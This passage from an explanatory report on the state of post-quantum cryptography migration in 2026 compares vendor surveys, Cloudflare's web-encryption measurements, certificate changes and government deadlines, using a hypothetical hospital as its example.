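| Axiad, August | Enterprises | Have no single person leading the migration | 46% | Credential management |
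| Entrust, January | 2,925 or 4,149 in six countries and regions | Are preparing for the post-quantum threat | 38% | Certificates and encryption hardware |
| Utimaco, March | 250 large US companies | Have implemented a solution to the quantum threat | 23% | Encryption hardware |
| PwC, October | Business leaders | Are implementing quantum-resistant measures | 21% | Consulting |
| Bain, February | IT and security executives | Have a defined roadmap | 9% | Consulting |

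Much of the spread probably comes from differences between the questions. Suppose the hospital's board has approved a budget for PQC, and its cloud service has switched on ML-KEM for the connection that carries patient records, but nobody has written a plan for the other systems. The hospital would count among the 83% with a budget. It could also say it had implemented a solution, since Utimaco's announcement doesn't define "solution". It would not be among the 9% with a roadmap.

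The two results on implementation are close, at 23% and 21%, but neither shows how much of its encryption an organisation has replaced. A bank could answer yes whether it had converted one system or most of its network.

Different questions can also produce conflicting results within one survey. Ponemon asked the organisations that were preparing which stage they had reached:

- 44% were building a strategy.
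- 32% were listing their encryption or making it easier to change.
- 21% were testing PQC in their own systems.

Only 38% of organisations were preparing, so the testers made up about 8% of the whole sample. Elsewhere in the report, Entrust says that 38% were testing PQC and 33% were implementing it. In the foreword, these are percentages of the organisations that were preparing, so about 27% of the whole sample would be testing or implementing PQC. In the main text, they are percentages of all respondents, which would mean that far more organisations were testing or implementing PQC than were preparing for it.

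Entrust also gives two sample sizes, 4,149 respondents in the introduction and 2,925 in the methods section. The second is probably correct, because the country totals add up to 2,925. That is a response rate of only 2.2%.

These results make the Thales figure believable as a measure of plans, but not of work under way. If 59% of organisations were already "prototyping and evaluating" PQC, as Thales wrote in February, they would outnumber those that Entrust found to be preparing in any way. The Utimaco survey is the closest comparison, because 451 Research also carried it out and Utimaco published it only a month later. Three-quarters of its respondents had not yet implemented a solution.

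The Entrust survey does show some movement. The share of organisations preparing fell from 41% to 38% in a year, but the share of preparing organisations that had reached testing rose from 10% to 21%. Testers therefore rose from about 4% to 8% of all respondents.

### Disagreement about inventories and harvested data

Organisations need to know what encryption they use before they can replace it, so several survey sponsors asked about inventories. In the Axiad survey, about 75% of respondents said they kept a continuously updated list of their certificates, keys and algorithms. Bain found that fewer than 40% of large enterprises had made a thorough inventory of their encryption. In the Entrust survey, 43% rated their visibility of their own encryption at 7 or more out of 10.

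The Axiad figure is probably too high. About half of the same respondents had never formally assessed whether their public-facing systems supported post-quantum key exchange, although this is one of the easiest things to check, since Cloudflare (2026) offers a free tool that tests any web address. Axiad also found that senior executives were more confident than the specialists who manage certificates, much as chief executives in the Thales survey reported fewer breaches. But Axiad surveyed only a small number of specialists, and they may not have known about inventories that other teams kept.

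The surveys also differ on how much organisations worry about HNDL. In the Thales survey, 61% of respondents named it as a concern, compared with over 70% in Utimaco's and only 27% in Entrust's. Entrust's respondents had to choose three concerns from nine, so random choices would have given each option 33%. Most of the other options were practical obstacles such as budgets and skills, and people already working on a migration may well think about its cost more often than about spying.

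All seven sponsors sell products or advice for the problem they asked about, so they benefit when readers think organisations are worried and unprepared. This incentive doesn't explain all the results, because Axiad's figures on inventories and Sectigo's on budgets make organisations look well prepared. Measurements don't depend on what respondents know or want to admit, but they cover a narrower part of the work.

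### Encryption in use on the web

If the hospital's website uses Cloudflare, a patient who opens the appointments page uses two encrypted connections, each with its own key. The first runs from the patient's browser to Cloudflare, and the second runs from Cloudflare to the hospital's own machine, called the origin server, to fetch the page. An attacker could record either connection.

Post-quantum key exchange has spread quickly in browsers. At the start of 2025, it protected 29% of human-generated web traffic on Cloudflare's network, according to InfoQ (2025). Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) reported that the share had passed half in the last week of October. By December 2026 it was 73%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cloudflare accelerates full shift to post-quantum encryption amid AI-driven cracking fears*.

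Cloudflare and browser makers, rather than website owners, did most of the work of moving sites on Cloudflare's network to post-quantum encryption. Cloudflare switched on a hybrid of ML-KEM and an elliptic curve for all of these sites in 2022, and heise online's *Cloudflare Report* attributes the rapid growth since then to browser updates. Once a visitor's browser had updated, its connections to Cloudflare used the new method automatically. A hospital that uses Cloudflare could therefore have answered "no" to every question in the surveys and still have had post-quantum protection on most visits to its website.

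Automated traffic is further behind. TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026*, which uses Cloudflare's data, counts requests from both people and software. The post-quantum share of all requests was 57% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 32% a year before. Bots made 35% of requests. If about 70% of people's requests were post-quantum, those requests account for roughly 45 of the 57 percentage points. The remaining 12 points must come from bots, so only about a third of bot requests used post-quantum keys. This estimate is rough, and the bots include search engines as well as companies' own programs, but it suggests that software without automatic browser updates changes more slowly.

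Support on origin servers better reflects what organisations have done themselves. Cloudflare's daily scan of its customers' servers found that about 15% supported the hybrid method in late September 2026 and 18% by December. The scan covers only servers that use TLS 1.3, the latest version of the web's encryption protocol. Servers limited to older versions cannot use the hybrid method, so the share of all servers must be lower.

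GeekRadar's *Cloudflare has two post-quantum charts. Only one counts requests* (2026) explains that the 73% browser figure counts requests, so a popular site counts for more, while the 18% server figure gives each server equal weight. Subtracting one from the other therefore doesn't show that 55% of visits lose their protection halfway. Suppose a hospital group has ten servers and one of them handles 90% of its visits. If only that server supports ML-KEM, 10% of the servers are ready, but that server can protect 90% of the visits on the second connection. The share of ready servers would still be 10% if only a quiet server supported it, but almost no visits would benefit.

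A server can also support a post-quantum method without using it. In September, Cloudflare began to reduce this gap with a feature that tests each TLS 1.3 server and prefers a post-quantum key wherever the server can handle one (Cloudflare, *Automatic Key Exchange*, 2026). A hospital that updates its server software should then get the protection without changing its Cloudflare settings.

These measurements cover only web traffic on one company's network. They exclude the hospital's backups, its internal network and the connection between its scanners and its archive. Tom's Hardware notes that corporate software usually adopts new standards later than consumer software, and names healthcare among the industries most reluctant to change.

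### Why a protected connection can still have an old certificate

Post-quantum key exchange protects the content of a connection, but the certificate and signature that identify a website to a browser still use RSA or elliptic curves. IT Masters Mag's *Cloudflare adelanta a 2027 su criptografía poscuántica* reports that the 73% of browser connections with post-quantum encryption still depend on traditional certificates.

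After Q-Day, an attacker could forge such a certificate and set up a convincing copy of the hospital's login page. Help Net Security's *Cloudflare moves up its post-quantum deadline* (2026) lists other ways an attacker could get in, including through keys for remote logins and the keys that programs use to identify themselves to each other. The traffic figures don't measure any of these risks.

Certificates have taken longer partly because post-quantum signatures are larger. An elliptic-curve signature is usually 64 bytes, while the smallest ML-DSA signature is 2,420 bytes, and a browser normally receives several signatures for each new connection. With PQC throughout, the browser and server would exchange about 15 kilobytes before the page began to load.

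Merkle Tree Certificates, which Cloudflare helped to design, avoid sending most of those signatures:

1. The issuer takes a large batch of certificates and computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of each one.
2. It combines the hashes in pairs and computes a new hash of each pair, and repeats this until a single hash remains at the top of the tree.
3. It signs the top hash, and browsers download it in advance.
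4. When a patient visits, the hospital's website sends its certificate and one hash from each level of the tree.
5. The browser combines them in order. If the result matches the top hash, the certificate belongs to the batch.

A tree with about a million certificates has 20 levels. With 32-byte hashes, the proof is 640 bytes, about a quarter the size of one ML-DSA signature.

Cloudflare plans to start issuing post-quantum website certificates in the first quarter of 2027 and has tested the system with Chrome, according to Help Net Security's *Post-quantum website certificates from Cloudflare are scheduled for early 2027* (2026). In September, Cloudflare was still waiting for Chrome, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla to accept it as a certificate issuer.

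The web will get the full benefit of post-quantum certificates only when browsers reject the old kind. Until then, an attacker with a quantum computer can forge an old certificate, even for a website that has a new one. Browsers cannot reject old certificates until nearly all websites have switched to the new ones.

### The stages of a migration

Mondaq's *Preparing For Post-quantum Encryption* warns that replacing encryption is not a simple substitution, because products, certificates, security modules and suppliers' services all have to support the new methods and work together. For the hospital, the work would go roughly like this:

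1. **Inventory.** The IT department lists every place where the hospital uses public-key encryption, such as its website, staff logins, backups and scanners. For each one it records the method, the supplier and how long the data must stay secret. Entrust's respondents chose the difficulty of this step as a leading concern more often than any other (41%).
2. **Priorities.** The connection that carries patient records comes early. So does equipment with a long working life, because a scanner bought in 2027 may still be in use in 2040.
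3. **Testing.** Staff try the new methods on copies of important systems and check that they work with those of laboratories and insurers.
4. **Replacement of key exchange.** Many systems need only a software update, but some older devices cannot run PQC, so the hospital has to replace them or isolate them from the rest of the network.
5. **Replacement of signatures and certificates.** The hospital issues new certificates and login keys, checks that its suppliers sign updates with a post-quantum method, and finally switches off the old methods.

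Organisations migrate key exchange before signatures because of "harvest now, decrypt later" (HNDL) attacks, in which attackers store encrypted data to decrypt once quantum computers are capable of it. The US government follows the same order. MeriTalk's *OMB Issues Marching Orders to Agencies for PQC Migration* describes a schedule that starts with inventories in 2026 and 2027, continues with pilots and key exchange until 2030, and moves to signatures in 2031.

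During testing, the hospital also has to choose between PQC alone and a hybrid of old and new methods. In the Entrust survey, 36% of organisations testing or implementing PQC planned to use a hybrid, 35% planned to use PQC alone and 25% had not decided. *UK post-quantum cryptography*, a comparison by the British technology trade body techUK, reports that France strongly encourages hybrids, while the UK mainly treats them as a temporary measure.

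Much of the work depends on suppliers, and Bain found that nearly three-quarters of cybersecurity leaders were waiting for them to develop solutions. Bain treats this as delay, but waiting is reasonable for some organisations. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Sets 2035 Deadline for Post-Quantum Cryptography Migration*, the NCSC expects many small and medium-sized organisations to receive PQC through their suppliers' normal upgrades. A dental practice that rents all its software can mostly wait, but a hospital with its own servers and medical devices at least needs to make an inventory and ask its suppliers when they will support PQC.

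### Certificates that last 47 days

The move to 47-day website certificates will force organisations to automate part of this work. Until March 2026, a public website certificate could last 398 days. The CA/Browser Forum cut the limit to 200 days that month, and it will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029.

Shorter lifetimes limit the damage from a stolen key, but they also mean more replacements. For the hospital's 500 certificates, the minimum number of replacements a year rises in steps:

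| Maximum lifetime | Applies from | Replacements a year |
|---|---|---|
| 398 days | Before March 2026 | About 460 |
| 200 days | March 2026 | About 910 |
| 100 days | March 2027 | About 1,830 |
| 47 days | March 2029 | About 3,880 |

If each replacement took half an hour by hand, meeting the 47-day limit would take about 1,940 hours a year, roughly one full-time job. If staff missed one certificate, patients trying to open the page would see a browser security warning.

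Software that automates certificate renewal has to track where each certificate is, request a new one and install it without breaking the website. The same software could later switch every certificate it manages to a post-quantum one at its next renewal, within 47 days.

However, automation solves only part of the problem. The new limit applies to public website certificates, not to the keys that sign software or the certificates inside the hospital's network. It also doesn't improve key exchange, which depends on the server's software. The surveys that emphasise the 47-day limit come from Entrust and Sectigo, which sell certificates and the tools for managing them, but the deadline applies whatever happens with quantum computers.

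### Government deadlines

The main change in 2026 was in the United States. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Issues Executive Order to Fast-Track Post-Quantum Migration* reports that President Trump signed an order on 22 June giving federal agencies until the end of 2030 to use post-quantum cryptography for key exchange in their most important systems, and until the end of 2031 to use it for signatures. The 2022 goal was to remove as much of the risk as feasible by 2035, which remains the target year for the agencies' other systems.

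| | Planning | Most important systems | Everything else | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal agencies | Migration plans by October 2026 | Key exchange by the end of 2030, signatures by the end of 2031 | 2035 | Yes |
| UK organisations | Inventory and plan by 2028 | 1 January 2031 | 2035 | No |
| EU member states | National roadmaps and first pilots by the end of 2026 | High-risk uses by 2030 | Medium-risk uses by 2035 | No, a coordinated roadmap |

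The American deadlines will affect many private companies through government contracts, although they do not apply to private companies in general. Techzine's *Should post-quantum encryption be implemented years earlier?* reports that the order gives officials until 19 December 2026 to propose a rule requiring government suppliers to use PQC by the end of 2030. Every agency must also appoint someone to lead its migration; 46% of the organisations in the Axiad survey had not done so.

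The UK's dates have not changed, but the NCSC has become more insistent. On 3 December, its chief executive, Richard Horne, urged organisations with valuable data or critical systems to focus on finishing their highest-priority work by 1 January 2031, according to the NCSC. The American deadline for key exchange is one day earlier.

Ann Dunkin, a former chief information officer of the US Department of Energy, said in FedScoop's *Agencies have four months to finalize quantum-ready migration plans* that 2031 was "way too late" because of HNDL. The hospital could meet the British date and still send four more years of patient records under the old encryption.

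Woollacott (2026), in *G7 sounds alarm on quantum cyber threats*, describes a joint advisory that the G7's cybersecurity working group issued in September. The group called on organisations in all sectors, not only critical infrastructure, to start moving to post-quantum cryptography (PQC). It also warned that quantum computers would let attackers impersonate trusted organisations and forge data, so it treats signatures as part of the problem, along with the secrecy of recorded traffic.

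### The warnings of December 2026

*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports a reason to hurry that doesn't depend on quantum computers. On 2 December, American agencies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect the security of some encryption now in use, though the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat. The National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to PQC.

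The NSA also told them to find and remove several methods it does not approve for those networks, including some that secure websites and sign software. It did not say anyone had broken those methods. For systems that cannot yet use PQC, the agency suggests larger versions of existing methods, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* adds that operators should isolate and monitor systems they cannot fix immediately.

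According to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026), the two companies confirmed on 5 December that unreleased models had found the weaknesses separately. They say the flaws lie in the underlying mathematics, do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to Anthropic's work on lattices. They are withholding their methods, so outsiders cannot yet judge how serious the flaws are. But if AI can weaken today's public-key cryptography on ordinary computers, recorded traffic could become readable before Q-Day.

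Large technology companies have made their deadlines earlier. Cloudflare (2026) moved its deadline for full post-quantum protection, including certificates and logins, from 2029 to 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to convert their own systems by mid-2027. When suppliers like these finish, part of their customers' work will be done too.

### Whether organisations are likely to meet the dates

The surveys suggest that many organisations will struggle to meet the first British milestone, a complete inventory and plan by 2028. In the Entrust survey, 31% of respondents in the UK and Ireland said their organisations were preparing, the lowest share of any region, and 39% had not considered the quantum threat. Bain's figure of 9% with a roadmap also suggests difficulty, although its respondents may have worked in other countries. But planning takes less time than migrating, so organisations that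 start in 2027 could still meet the 2028 date.

The dates around the end of 2030 are harder to meet. The share of origin servers that Cloudflare counts as ready rose from about 15% to 18% in roughly nine weeks. If it kept rising by three percentage points every nine weeks, all of them would be ready towards the end of 2031. Both figures are rounded, so the date at that pace could be anywhere from mid-2030 to early 2034. Growth will not be constant either, since a software update could convert many servers at once and the last old machines may stay in place for years. The calculation also covers only key exchange on web servers, which is one of the easier parts of the work.

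Still, an organisation doesn't have to convert everything by then. If the hospital starts at the end of 2026 and needs five years, it will finish at the end of 2031, a year after the deadline for its most important systems but four years before the final one. It can meet both deadlines by converting the patient records first. If it starts with the easiest systems, it could be 80% finished at the end of 2030 and still be sending those records under the old encryption.

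The surveys may already understate current efforts. The Thales, Entrust, Utimaco and Bain respondents answered before the June executive order, and none of the seven surveys could reflect the December warnings. An organisation that planned only to evaluate PQC by early 2028 may now find that a supplier or government customer wants it in use soon afterwards.
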